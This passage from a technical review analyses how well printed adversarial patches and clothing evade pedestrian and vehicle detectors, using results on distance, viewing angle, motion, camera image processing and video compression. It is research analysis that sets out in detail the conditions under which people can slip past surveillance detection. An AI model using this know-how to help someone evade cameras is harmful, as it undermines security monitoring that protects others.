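| 50 m | 100% | 100% | 98% | too few people to tell |

Up to 38 m, the detector found nearly everyone without a patch, so the pattern caused the misses at those distances. At 50 m, the pattern caused almost none of them. The group's reported average of 76% includes the meaningless 100% in the last row of the table. Without that row, the average is 72%, and correcting for people the detector would have missed anyway lowers it to 70%. The result still holds, but only because the pattern performed well at distances where the detector works well.

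The table also shows that, contrary to the usual expectation, this patch was weakest near the camera and strongest from 15 to 28 m, probably because its coarse shapes suit distant views. Someone carrying it towards a camera would pass through the weak range, where the detector found the person in about 60% of the images. An alarm that reacts to a few detections would probably go off before the person reached the door, but a tracker that needs to follow the person across a car park would perform much worse.

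Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The random patch "succeeded" in 15% of images at 28 m but only 1% at 38 m, and distance doesn't explain the drop. Images from a single trial show the same person in the same place and light, so 90 images provide far fewer than 90 independent tests. Fixed displays can make testing more repeatable, which is why *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) shows its patches on a flat screen.

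A simulation by Wang and colleagues shows more clearly how badly a missing baseline can mislead. They rendered a person at distances from 3 to 9 m in several adversarial patterns and in unoptimised random camouflage. YOLOv5 missed the person in random camouflage 16.8% of the time at 3 m and 32.2% at 9 m. The miss rate for the Leuven patch rose more steeply, from 1.4% to 28.1%, but was lower than the rate for random camouflage at every distance. The rise shows only that the detector had more trouble with distant people.

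The group's own design, AdvTiles, had success rates of 95.9% at 3 m and 60.8% at 9 m. The second formula, with random camouflage as the baseline, gives about 95% and 42%, a much steeper fall. Random camouflage is an imperfect baseline because it covers all the clothing and may itself make a person harder to detect. A person in ordinary clothes at the same distance would be a better comparison.

### Patches tested against other detectors

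A camera's operator may use a different detector from the one the patch's designer had. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested two patches against seven detectors at the same distances as before. They computed one patch for YOLOv5 and the other jointly for two versions of Mask R-CNN. The table gives average success rates, with an asterisk where the patch was computed for that detector.

| Detector | Random patch | Patch made for YOLOv5 | Patch made for both Mask R-CNNs |
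|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 5% | 74%* | 79% |
| Mask R-CNN (ResNet) | 7% | 34% | 74%* |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin) | 12% | 29% | 71%* |
| Fast R-CNN | 9% | 26% | 77% |
| RetinaNet (PVT) | 19% | 34% | 87% |
| YOLOv8 | 4% | 49% | 80% |
| Deformable DETR | 6% | 63% | 75% |

The YOLOv5 patch transferred well only to Deformable DETR. Some of its other results overstate its effect, because the random patch also had some success. With the random patch as the baseline, the 34% rate against RetinaNet falls to about 19%, and the rates against Fast R-CNN and the Swin version of Mask R-CNN fall to about the same level.

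The patch made for two detectors reached at least 75% on all five that it was not made for. Against YOLOv5 it did five points better than the patch made for YOLOv5, but that gap is too small to mean much with three trials. Not knowing the detector is therefore less of an obstacle than the first patch's results suggest, at least among these models.

The newest of these detectors, YOLOv8, dates from 2023. There is less evidence on current detectors, and it comes from rendered images. A texture that Wang and colleagues computed for YOLOv8 had a success rate of 63% against YOLO26. Older adversarial shirts did worse against current detectors in the photographs that Liang and colleagues tested, but no one wore Wang's texture in front of a camera in that test.

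### The printed patches that failed under a drone

In the drone test by Hartnett and colleagues, still the clearest negative result, no printed patch worked in any frame. They computed the patches with Lee and Kolter's method and filmed 22 sequences in the Mojave Desert, with some patches on a Jeep and others beside its route.

The patches worked when software pasted them into pictures of the same desert, so the scenery did not cause the failure. A phone picture of a white wall produced no false detections, so the prints caused the ones in the close-up pictures. But when the group used a phone to photograph the Jeep with several prints attached, the effect disappeared, which fits their suspicion that scale was the main cause.

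The patches in one set were each 160 pixels wide and designed for satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground. At that scale, a patch would be 48 m wide, but the largest print was 1.2 m wide. Such a print covers about 10 pixels when the example camera films it from 120 m. The researchers tried random resizing for only one patch, and varied its width from 80 to 320 pixels. Even the smallest of those widths is far larger than 10 pixels, so that patch's failure does not rule out a patch designed for the right range of sizes.

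The test is also hard to generalise from because the detector for satellite images was poor even without patches. Its mean average precision was 0.05, compared with 0.28 for the winner of the competition that supplied the images. Some of the patches were also bad at hiding vehicles in digital tests. Against the detector trained on drone pictures, the larger patch caused many false detections but only reduced average recall from 0.77 to 0.73. Average recall measures how many real vehicles the detector finds.

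Hartnett and colleagues concluded that such patches posed no serious threat to overhead detection with the methods of the time. They also suspected that even a far bigger budget would hardly help anyone make patches that work in a wide range of real conditions, and that doing so might be impossible. The full-distance study weakens that broader claim, since one patch kept working as its width in the image shrank severalfold. It doesn't overturn the result for aerial cameras, because its targets were people on the ground and its researchers simulated the relevant distances in advance.

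### Which cameras the researchers used

None of the cameras named in these studies is a surveillance camera. Cheng and colleagues used three phones, the researchers who tested patch defences used an iPhone, Lee and Kolter used a webcam, and Hartnett and colleagues used a drone.

The distances therefore need converting before they apply to an installation. Suppose the phone's lens covers 70° and the detector shrinks every frame to 640 pixels wide. At 41 m, the detector then receives about 11 pixels per metre, the same as from the example camera at 29 m. The sheet covers roughly 8 × 6 pixels. If the detector instead examines full-size frames 4,000 pixels wide, the equivalent distance is about 14 m.

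## Filming tests with raised cameras, turned bodies and moving targets

For *AdvSerial*, the study of roadside pedestrian detectors, researchers at Beihang University in Beijing filmed people in printed clothing with a Hikvision surveillance camera, mounted 3 m high indoors and 5 m high outdoors. Its picture is 1,920 pixels wide and its lens covers 87.6°, so it records almost the same number of pixels per metre as the example camera. Some other tests of angle and movement used cardboard figures, toy cars or people standing about a metre from the lens.

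### Designing for a view from above

Most designers of earlier patterns pasted a flat square onto photos of people and varied its size, rotation and brightness. Those changes don't reproduce how a raised camera makes the pattern look shorter, or how the arms cover a different part of the print with every step. They also don't reproduce folds. A pleat 3 cm deep hides about 6 cm of cloth and brings the shapes on either side that much closer together.

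According to *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), designers usually account for turning bodies and creasing cloth by repeating the pattern across the garment, rendering a 3D model of a person wearing it from many directions, and bending the print with a thin plate spline, a mathematical warp that stretches an image smoothly. A smooth warp imitates a gentle crease much better than a deep fold. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulate the movement of the cloth itself. They argue that patterns optimised one frame at a time lose their effect over a long video because the wearer's pose and the garment's shape keep changing. Their program optimises shirts, trousers and hats over whole walking sequences, and they report that the printed garments reliably suppressed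 detection indoors and outdoors.

The Beihang group computed its pattern on three kinds of image at once: photographs with a flat patch pasted on, single views of a clothed 3D figure in a random pose seen from a random direction, and rendered sequences of eight consecutive frames showing the figure in motion. A simulated skeleton moves the body and the cloth together, so the arms hide parts of the chest and the print bends with the limbs. The pattern covers about 85% of the body, and the backgrounds come from roadside cameras.

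The consecutive frames enter the calculation through an extra term, the serial frame loss:

$$L_{serial} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t w_t S_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

$S_t$ is close to 1 when the detector's score in frame $t$ is well below the threshold, and close to 0 when it is well above. The weight $w_t$ grows with the number of consecutive frames immediately before frame $t$ in which the detector missed the person. A detection after a long run of misses is therefore penalized more than one after a short run. This makes the program less likely to choose patterns that hide the person only intermittently.

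These techniques raised the success rate modestly. On a small version of YOLOv5, a pattern computed without the moving poses, the serial loss or the group's method of smoothing the seams between repeated tiles had a success rate of 82.75%. Adding the poses and the serial loss raised it to 86.22%, and smoothing the seams raised it to 89.85%. Each figure is an average over three separately computed patterns whose results differed little, so the gain is probably real, but most of the pattern's effect did not depend on the consecutive frames.

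### What the Hikvision camera recorded

The group collected 525 images of people in adversarial clothing made for YOLOv5 and 525 of people without it. The detector's confidence was below 0.5 in 392 of the adversarial images, which the paper reports as a success rate of 74.8%. Mean confidence fell from 84.3% to 39.4%. The success rate is about 15 percentage points lower than in the test of the method's components, which presumably used rendered images. The group found no significant difference between indoor and outdoor success rates and averaged them, so the paper gives no separate results for the two camera heights.

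The paper also compares the pattern with earlier ones, all computed for YOLOv2 and covering the same area of clothing. Several of the same researchers had earlier designed AdvReal, using simulated creases and lighting.

| Clothing | Missed by YOLOv2 | Missed by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 17% | 6% |
| Adversarial Texture | 40% | 20% |
| T-SEA | 46% | 23% |
| Leuven patch | 53% | 26% |
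| AdvReal | 54% | 30% |
| NAP (natural-looking) | 69% | 27% |
| AdvSerial | 90% | 79% |

The paper's abstract reports the 90% as a physical-world result, but its conclusion reports it as a simulation result. The figures in the YOLOv2 comparison probably come from the filmed images, because every percentage corresponds to a whole number of images out of 525, and several are impossible with the 3,696 images of the rendered test set. With plain white clothing as the baseline, AdvSerial's rate falls only slightly, to 88%, while the Leuven patch's falls to 43% and Adversarial Texture's to 28%. The patterns made for frontal views were much weaker than AdvSerial, but they still worked against this old detector.

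The second column is less trustworthy because the 79% is hard to reconcile with results elsewhere in the paper, where AdvSerial patterns computed for YOLO detectors succeed against Faster R-CNN in only 4 to 30% of cases.

The YOLOv2 pattern was much less effective against newer detectors. YOLOv8n still found 64% of the people wearing it, YOLOv10n found 67%, and YOLOv12n found 92%. These are the smallest versions of each model, which are usually the easiest to fool. The Leuven patch was even less effective, with the same three detectors finding 92 to 97% of its wearers. A pattern computed for YOLOv12n might do better, but the group did not film one.

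To test distance, the group filmed a person walking along the camera's line of sight, 5 to 30 m away. At 30 m, 40 cm of cloth covers about 13 pixels. YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly scored the person below 0.5, and YOLOv5 made only occasional correct detections. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR detected the person more reliably close up but got worse at medium and long range. The paper shows these results as scatter plots and doesn't give a success rate for each distance. It also claims high effectiveness at up to 40 m, although the filming stopped at 30 m. In poor light, the detectors lost 2 to 5 m of their usual range even when the person wore ordinary clothes, so missed detections at the longest distances are weak evidence that the pattern works.

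### Steep views and views from behind

The group used simulation to test the downward angle, moving virtual cameras in an arc 10 m from a rendered person, from directly in front, over the head, to directly behind. AdvSerial's success rate was close to 100% up to 60° and then declined, reaching 57.3% between 80° and 90°. In that range, two earlier designs, Adversarial Texture and NAP, stayed above about 75%. According to the group, when the camera is almost overhead, the head and upper body hide the torso, where AdvSerial's most effective shapes are, while a uniform texture remains visible on the shoulders.

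The paper recommends mounting cameras to look down at more than 45°, because a person's body then hides part of their clothing. This helps very little with a camera 5 m up, which looks down at someone's chest at more than 45° only when they are within 3.7 m horizontally, and at more than 80° only within about 65 cm. People farther away appear at the shallower angles where the pattern did best in the simulation. The paper reports outdoor filming at 45° to 9.5°, but those angles are measured to the ground at the person's feet. Measured to the chest, they are about 37° to 7°.

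A second simulation, built with the benchmark PADetBench, casts doubt on the near-perfect rates. It shows people from eight sides, at a fixed downward angle of 60° and a distance of 8 to 12 m. On a sunny day, the detector missed 6% of people without a pattern and 29% to 46% of people with one of five AdvSerial patterns. In simulated fog, it missed 56% to 79% of people with a pattern, but also 26% of those without one.

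Turning the body caused the clearest failures on film. The group recorded people from all sides at a distance of 3 m, which must be horizontal because the outdoor camera was more than 3 m above their heads. Clothing made to fool YOLOv5 succeeded more than 80% of the time from the front and sides, but less often from some angles behind the person. For YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, success dropped almost to zero in a few sectors behind the person. In the simulation, the success rate behind the person was at least 95%, but the cameras passed over the head and behind the figure in a single arc, so they did not cover the oblique rear views where the filmed clothing could fail.

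In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied side angles with fake stop signs, printed images that make a detector report a sign where there is none. When they optimised an image's pixels directly, it worked at the angles used in training but poorly at others. They had more success steering an image generator towards designs that work from many angles. In photographs of the prints taken at 15 angles, up to 70° to either side, this raised the average success rate from 28% to 52% with one existing generation method and from 23% to 66% with another. A flat sign has no arms or folds, so the test isolates the effect of angle. It also shows that a designer can recover a good part of the success lost at side angles. Ji and colleagues trained only on horizontal angles and list the lack of vertical ones as a limitation.

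### Cardboard figures and real people

People never repeat a pose exactly, which makes it hard to compare two patterns fairly. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* avoids this problem by using life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities. The researchers placed their flat screen in front of each cut-out in a laboratory with controlled lighting. For comparison, they also showed a black screen and a square of random noise.

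The researchers made their own patches from superpixels, small areas of a single colour whose borders shift while the program optimises the patch. These areas are meant to survive shrinking better than fine texture does. When the researchers pasted two of these patches into photographs, YOLOv2's average precision fell to 22% with one and 16% with the other, compared with 25% for the Leuven patch. A patch needed at least about 1,000 superpixels to have much effect.

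The researchers filmed the cut-outs from 2 to 9 m away, at side angles of up to 45° either way and vertical angles of up to 20° either way. They measured the detector's average top score instead of counting misses. The superpixel patches lowered the score more than the Leuven patch at most distances and angles. All the patches tended to become less effective with distance, but the decline was erratic, with large spikes that differed between cut-outs. The researchers suspect that losses in the camera and the ambient light were responsible. The detector's scores for cut-outs without a patch also fell with distance, so a low score at 9 m does not by itself show that a patch worked.

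The results only roughly matched the researchers' expectation that the patches would work best from straight ahead and weaken steadily towards both sides, and some patches kept an effect at the most extreme angles. This is less surprising for the vertical angles than for the horizontal ones, because a tilt of 20° shortens a patch by only 6%, while a turn of 45° narrows it by 29%. A camera 5 m high looks down at a person's chest at 20° from about 10 m away, so these tests don't cover people closer to it than that.

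The researchers then tried one superpixel patch and the Leuven patch on real people, who turned, moved the patch off centre or stretched out their limbs. Both patches failed in most cases involving a shift or rotation. Results also depended on lighting and the person's pose. The researchers did not compare the two patches' scores in this test because they could not recreate each scene exactly. They also tried the patches on other detectors in the laboratory, but considered the results too weak to report.

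In the tests with a cut-out and a screen, the patches kept some effect at 45°. Those conditions favoured the patches, because a cut-out holds still and never covers the screen with an arm, and a screen gives off its own light and cannot crease. When a real person was filmed, a small change of position was often enough for the detector to find them again.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports a more systematic test of angle, using volunteers who wore a printed patch 24 cm square. The volunteers faced the camera directly or at 30° to either side, at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, and the researchers ran 20 trials of each combination. The researchers describe the success rate as consistently high from the front and acceptable at 30°, and found the patch more effective at 1 to 1.5 m than at 0.5 m.

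At 1.5 m, the example camera would record the patch about 154 pixels wide, and a 30° turn narrows it by only 13%. Twenty trials also leave a wide margin of error. If the trials are independent and a patch succeeds in 16 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%, so moderate differences between two angles may be due to chance.

### Motion blur and moving cloth

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested directly whether motion blur disables a patch. They were studying how to protect detectors that find cars in images taken by raised cameras and drones. Driving real cars fast in a small area would have been dangerous, so they fixed printed patches to the roofs of three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors. An unprotected detector gave the moving cars an average confidence of 0.92 without patches and 0.11 with them. For a version trained further on pictures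 of a street, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.23. A third version, trained with the group's defence, scored 0.65 without patches and 0.59 with them.

So blur does not necessarily stop a pattern from working, but the averages obscure some detections. The average confidence of 0.11 has a standard deviation of 0.29, and since confidence cannot fall below zero, some views must have scored high. For example, both figures would result if one view in eight scored about 0.87 and the rest scored zero.

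The test also doesn't show how much blur a pattern can withstand, because the results don't include the length of the smear or scores for the same toy cars standing still. At an exposure of 1/30 of a second, a walking person's smear is about an eighth of the width of a 40 cm patch, but the smear on the toy cars could have covered a larger or smaller share of the pattern. More importantly, a car roof is rigid and stays turned towards a camera above it, whereas cloth on a walking person folds and the forearms pass in front of it. Little besides the body of a car is visible from above, while a person's head, arms and legs remain visible around a patch.

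*AdvSerial* reports the closest test with cloth. It used ten videos, five filmed indoors and five outdoors, of people going through six kinds of posture and movement. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a small version of YOLOv5 still detected the person.

| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a pattern | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
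| NAP | 75% | 79% | 89% | 85% | 83% | 73% |
| Adversarial Texture | 8% | 22% | 61% | 53% | 49% | 17% |
| AdvReal | 14% | 23% | 52% | 57% | 42% | 12% |
| AdvSerial | 9% | 18% | 29% | 36% | 16% | 8% |

Detection rose sharply when people walked, but blur is probably not the main reason. Swinging the arms while standing still made every pattern much weaker, even though the chest hardly moves. The detector also found runners less often than walkers, whereas blur alone would have made runners easier to detect because their chests move faster. The group attributes the change mostly to self-occlusion, in which the wearer's limbs hide parts of the print. Wide movements also show the detector more of the body's outline. Neither explanation accounts for the low detection rate among runners, which may be due to chance because there were only ten videos.

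The patterns also rank differently than in the earlier comparison. NAP came second against YOLOv2 but last here, while Adversarial Texture, previously the weakest of the optimised patterns, matched AdvSerial on people standing still. The two tests used different detectors, which may explain some of the difference. A ranking from one test therefore does not reliably predict how the patterns will perform on another system.

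None of these tests controlled the exposure time while a person in adversarial clothing walked past the camera. In daylight, a surveillance camera can use exposures short enough to keep motion blur within a pixel or two. The group filmed a person walking in poor light, but the person moved along the line of sight, where sideways blur is smallest. No one has tested whether printed clothing still works on someone crossing a car park at dusk.

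How long the detector misses someone also matters. The detector found people walking in AdvSerial clothing 36% of the time. If that figure is a share of frames, it would detect a person about nine times a second on average in 25-frame-a-second video, although the detections may come in clusters. In a simulated road junction with a camera 4.5 m high, YOLOv2's longest run of missed frames was typically about 11 (0.4 seconds at 25 frames a second), and the longest of all was about 29 (1.2 seconds).

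Gaps like these affect some trackers much more than others. A tracker links detections of the same person from frame to frame. In the group's simulations, AdvSerial lengthened the longest gap from 10 to 74 frames for DeepSORT, which depends heavily on regular detections, and from 8 to 47 for ByteTrack. The longest gap stayed at 13 frames for QDTrack, which compares a person's appearance across frames. It grew only from 6 to 8 for SiamRPN++, which tracks the person using an image from an earlier frame and doesn't need new detections.

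### How far clothing improves on a patch

A pattern over the whole garment stays partly in view when the wearer turns. Wang and colleagues report that AdvTiles, their full-garment camouflage, had a success rate above 90% when filmed from most angles around a full turn. The rate for AdvCaT, an earlier camouflage design, varied widely with the angle, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes a test of clothing designed to fool detectors that combine an ordinary and a thermal camera. The researchers used an iPhone and a thermal camera to film volunteers wearing the clothing in groups of two to four, from all sides and at 2 to 15 m. They report that it evaded several such detectors.

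Clothing fully covered in an adversarial pattern still works better from some directions than others. AdvSerial clothing, for example, is weaker in some sectors behind the wearer. The arms can also still cover part of the print. Adversarial Texture also repeats across the whole garment, yet the detector found 53% of the people walking in it. Full coverage mainly helps when a person turns away, and simulating the body in motion seems to help with the other problems. However, simulating motion does not fully explain AdvSerial's lead, since the pattern computed without moving poses was already strong.

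Across these tests, turning away from the camera weakens a pattern more than a moderate downward camera angle does. There is little evidence for this comparison, because the cut-out tests stopped at 20° vertically and the only systematic results for steeper views come from AdvSerial's simulations.

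## Tests that vary the camera's processing and compression

In most of the filmed tests, researchers changed the wearer's distance, pose or direction and left the camera on automatic settings. Exposure, image processing and compression can alter a pattern even when the wearer stands still at a favourable distance.

### Automatic exposure

An exposure program measures the picture's brightness (metering) and compares it with a target. If the picture is too dark, the program opens the lens aperture, if the lens allows it, then lengthens the shutter time and finally raises the gain, the amplification of the sensor's signal. At 25 frames a second, the shutter time cannot exceed 1/25 of a second, so a camera at night soon depends on gain.

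Metering usually averages over the whole frame or a few large zones. At 10 m from the example camera, a 40 cm patch covers 0.07% of the frame, so the surroundings determine how bright it looks in the image. A person in a doorway with a sunlit street behind them looks too dark, and a person under a floodlight in a dark yard looks too bright.

The table shows what this does to three tones of a print, on a scale from 0 to 255. It assumes that black ink reflects 5% as much light as white paper and the mid-tone 25%, and that the camera brightens dark tones with a simple gamma curve (exponent 1/2.2). "Full" exposure is the highest exposure at which white paper still falls within the scale.

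| Exposure | Black ink | Mid-tone | White paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 19 | 39 | 72 |
| One quarter | 35 | 72 | 136 |
| Full | 65 | 136 | 255 |
| Four times | 123 | 255 | 255 |

At four times the full exposure, the mid-tone and the white paper both reach the top of the scale and look identical, an effect called clipping. Clipping removes every shape drawn in the lighter tones, regardless of size, whereas distance and blur remove small shapes first.

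Underexposure keeps the tones in order but squeezes them into 53 levels instead of 190, so noise can hide the differences between them. The number of photons a cell catches varies randomly by about the square root of its average. If a cell catches 100 photons from white paper and its neighbour catches 80 from light grey, the difference of 20 is only about twice the noise in either reading. Averaged over a blotch four cells wide and four high, the noise drops to about 2.5 and the difference is easy to detect. Raising the gain multiplies both signal and noise, so it doesn't bring back the fine texture.

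Designers simulate random changes in brightness and contrast, as in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, but these affect the whole patch evenly. Direct sun on one shoulder can clip part of a print and leave the rest intact, and such partial damage seems to make patterns much less effective. In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deleted random parts of patches in software and measured the average precision of YOLOv2. It was 33% with the Leuven patch intact, and rose to 51% with a tenth of the patch deleted and 75% with three tenths deleted. They attribute this to the optimisation adjusting all parts of a patch together, which makes each part depend on the others. Their own patch, computed with random blocks missing, held average precision to 22% with a tenth deleted and 46% with three tenths deleted. Deletion is only a loose comparison for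 clipping, because a clipped area still covers the clothing, but the pattern in that area is lost in both cases.

The exposure time also sets the length of the motion smear. Many sensors use a rolling shutter, which exposes the picture one row after another, as *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes. This could slant a moving pattern, but the effect on a walker is tiny. If the example camera takes 1/30 of a second to go through its 1,080 rows, it covers the 38 rows of the patch at 10 m in about 1.2 milliseconds. A walker moves less than 2 mm in that time, while each pixel covers 10 mm.

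### Colour, noise and sharpening

The image signal processor (ISP) then builds a colour picture. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) gives a compact formula for the central steps:

$$I = \Gamma\left(M\,\left(D(R) \odot g\right)\right)$$

$R$ is the raw sensor readings. $D$ fills in the two colours that each cell did not measure, and $g$ multiplies red, green and blue by separate gains to correct for the colour of the light. $M$ converts the sensor's colours into standard ones by mixing the three channels, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma curve.

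When the camera fills in colours from neighbouring cells, it spreads each cell's noise over several pixels. The grain becomes small coloured blotches, which a filter can't easily separate from the small shapes in a print.

White balance depends on the camera's estimate of the light's colour. A warm lamp might give off red, green and blue in the proportions 1 to 0.7 to 0.4. To make white paper look white, the camera needs gains of 1, 1.43 and 2.5. If it underestimates the warmth and uses 1, 1.2 and 1.6, the paper looks pale orange and every other colour in the print shifts too. A gain of 2.5 on blue also multiplies the noise in that channel by 2.5. Under a low-pressure sodium street lamp, which emits almost a single colour, no gains can restore the print's colours, because red and green inks differ only in brightness.

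Many noise filters average each pixel with neighbours of similar value, which preserves the border between two strongly different colours but removes faint texture. Video cameras often average successive frames as well. This works when the pattern is on a wall, but if a walking person is wearing it, averaging can mix the print with whatever was in the same place a moment earlier. Cameras usually filter more heavily as the gain rises, so in dim light a pattern loses detail to both the added noise and the stronger filtering.

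Sharpening works in the opposite direction. A common method blurs the picture, finds the difference from the original and adds that difference back:

$$I' = I + k\,(I - \bar{I})$$

where $\bar{I}$ is the blurred picture and $k$ sets the strength. Take an edge between areas with values of 100 and 150, blur it over three pixels and set $k$ to 1. The pixels on either side of the edge become 83 and 167, so the step grows from 50 to 83. Stripes one pixel wide gain even more, from a difference of 50 to 117. Sharpening cannot restore detail that never reached the sensor, but it can strengthen what did, so there is no general reason to expect camera processing to weaken a pattern.

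### One scene photographed with six devices

Wei and colleagues tested this by photographing the same scenes with a Sony α7R IV, a Canon camera and four phones. In each scene, one person held a patch while another stood nearby without one. They took five images per device in each of four sessions, or 20 images per device and 120 per patch. The detector was a YOLOv5 model trained further on the INRIA pedestrian images. The table gives success rates as percentages. T-SEA is the earlier design meant to fool many detectors, and the last three rows are versions of the group's own patch.

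| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leuven patch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
| T-SEA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Computed without an ISP | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| Computed with random ISP settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
| Computed with hostile ISP settings | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

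To compute the last patch, the group needed an ISP through which a program could trace how each pixel of the patch affects the detector's score. Conventional ISP software does not allow this, so they trained a neural network to imitate one, using 2,270 pairs of pictures from an open-source simulator. The network accepts six settings for colour, tone and noise removal. Two procedures then take turns. For 20 steps, the program changes the patch to hide people better. For the next 20, it leaves the patch alone and changes the six ISP settings to make people easier to find. In symbols, the search is for

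$$\max_P \min_\Theta \; L(P, \Theta)$$

where $P$ is the patch, $\Theta$ the ISP settings and $L$ the detector's error. The finished patch therefore has to work under the settings that harm it most.

The differences between devices are less certain than they look. A patch with a true success rate of 70% on every device would vary by about 10 percentage points from one set of 20 images to the next, and the two weaker versions of the group's patch vary by about that much. The Leuven patch varies slightly more than chance predicts, but the difference between its 35% on the Canon and 0% on the iPhone is only seven images, and images from one session closely resemble each other. The confidence scores are better evidence that the device matters. Wei and colleagues report that these scores stayed fairly stable across devices for the person without a patch but changed considerably for the person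 holding one. In one scene with the patch computed without an ISP, the score for the person holding it was 0.92 on the Redmi phone and below 0.25 on the iPhone.

The improvement from about 70% to 96% is substantial. It came entirely from the hostile settings, since a simulated ISP with random settings brought no gain on average. This fits the full-distance study, in which stronger random changes to colour and noise made patches worse.

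Modelling the camera explains only part of the lead over the Leuven patch, because the version computed without an ISP already beat that patch by more than 50 points. In the group's digital test, the Leuven patch hid only 19.7% of people before any simulated processing, so the devices could not lower its success rate much further. T-SEA's success rate fell from 44.5% in the digital test to almost nothing in the photographs. The researchers attribute this drop to T-SEA making the detector draw several boxes on a person, because in the photographs they counted even a box over half the body as a detection.

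None of the six devices is a surveillance camera, and the test used still photographs. The main text gives no distance or light level. The group left out exposure, which it considers hard to simulate, so the hostile settings never included clipped highlights or a long exposure at dusk. The test also did not vary background, light and viewpoint together in a controlled way. According to *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, no attack in the literature had yet been shown to withstand changes in all three in a realistic physical test unless the attacker had full knowledge of the target.

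### Whether processing weakens patterns

Wei and colleagues gave the ISP the defender's role in their method because, they write, ISP processing inherently weakens attacks. Their own digital results mostly suggest the opposite. They pasted nine patches into the INRIA test pictures and ran the detector with no added processing and with four simulated ISPs. AdvCloak and LAP are two other earlier designs.

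| Patch | Success with no added ISP | Range over four ISPs | Average over four ISPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3% | 8.5–14.9% | 11.3% |
| Leuven patch | 19.7% | 22.9–38.3% | 30.0% |
| Adversarial T-shirt | 14.6% | 14.1–21.9% | 19.0% |
| AdvCloak | 12.6% | 15.8–30.4% | 23.7% |
| NAP (natural-looking) | 7.4% | 8.8–16.9% | 13.1% |
| LAP | 5.6% | 10.1–17.2% | 12.8% |
| Adversarial Texture | 8.8% | 13.3–20.3% | 16.3% |
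| T-SEA | 44.5% | 44.7–53.0% | 49.5% |
| Group's own patch | 54.4% | 57.4–73.8% | 66.0% |

Success rose in 35 of the 36 combinations of patch and ISP. In the remaining one, success fell by half a point for the Adversarial T-shirt pattern.

Part of the rise comes from the processing itself, which also made people carrying random noise harder to find. Compared with random noise under the same ISP, NAP has practically no effect without added processing and an effect of at most about 3% with it. The Leuven patch still improves with processing, from 13% to an average of 21%, and the group's own patch improves from 51% to 62%. Some of the simulated settings evidently made these patches stronger, perhaps by raising their contrast.

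The test also lacks an unprocessed baseline, because the INRIA photographs had already been through a real camera's processing before the simulated ISP processed them again. The table lists a detector confidence threshold of 0.001, far lower than an alarm would use.

The claim that ISPs weaken attacks is based on research into perturbations too faint for a person to notice. A noise filter can easily remove a change of a few brightness levels, but a printed pattern uses the full range of the inks. In the group's table, the only consistent sign of weakening is a rise in the detector's average precision. With T-SEA, it rose from 21.2% to between 22.8% and 27.0% under the four ISPs, but T-SEA lowers average precision partly by causing false boxes. The results therefore give an operator no reason to rely on the ISP as a defence. They suggest that a pattern's strength on one camera poorly predicts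 its strength on another.

### Perturbations tuned to one camera

*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* shows how strong that dependence can be. The researchers displayed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor and photographed them with an industrial camera. They added a faint perturbation to the raw data and passed the result through each of four ISPs: two hardware chips, one designed for cars, and two simple software versions. Copies of the same image classifier, each adjusted to one ISP's output, then labelled the pictures.

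When the researchers optimised a perturbation for one ISP alone, it fooled the classifier behind that ISP in 93.5% to 98.2% of cases and behind the others in 14.5% to 94.3%. They then added a penalty for any change in the classifier's answer behind the other three ISPs. Success on the chosen ISP stayed between 92.2% and 98.2%, while the rate on the others fell to at most 4.8%. The perturbed pictures from the different ISPs had similar large-scale structure but differed in places. For example, one chip suppressed the perturbation in dark areas.

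The researchers added these perturbations after the sensor had recorded the scene, so no one could wear them. A second experiment came closer to a wearable pattern by showing the perturbed picture on a monitor and changing only the camera's lens, not its ISP. Perturbations made for one lens succeeded about 90% of the time with that lens and less than 10% with the other. The researchers think these perturbations exploit the spatial frequencies that a particular lens transmits.

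The monitor was stationary and directly faced the camera. A print on a moving person would appear at many sizes and angles, which would probably obscure such subtle differences.

### What a video encoder discards

After the ISP, the encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. In the usual form of chroma subsampling, it keeps a brightness value for every pixel but only one pair of colour values for each square of four pixels. At 10 m from the example camera, the 38-pixel-wide patch keeps 38 × 38 brightness samples but only 19 × 19 colour samples. Red and green stripes of equal brightness, each one pixel wide, blend into a muddy colour.

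How much chroma subsampling matters depends on whether the frame is shrunk before or after encoding. If software shrinks the decoded frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide, the patch ends up 13 pixels wide. The decoded frame has 19 colour samples across the patch, so subsampling removes almost no detail that the shrinking wouldn't remove anyway. If the camera instead shrinks the picture before encoding and sends the detector a 640-pixel-wide stream, the encoder halves the colour detail of a patch that is only 13 pixels wide, leaving six or seven colour samples across.

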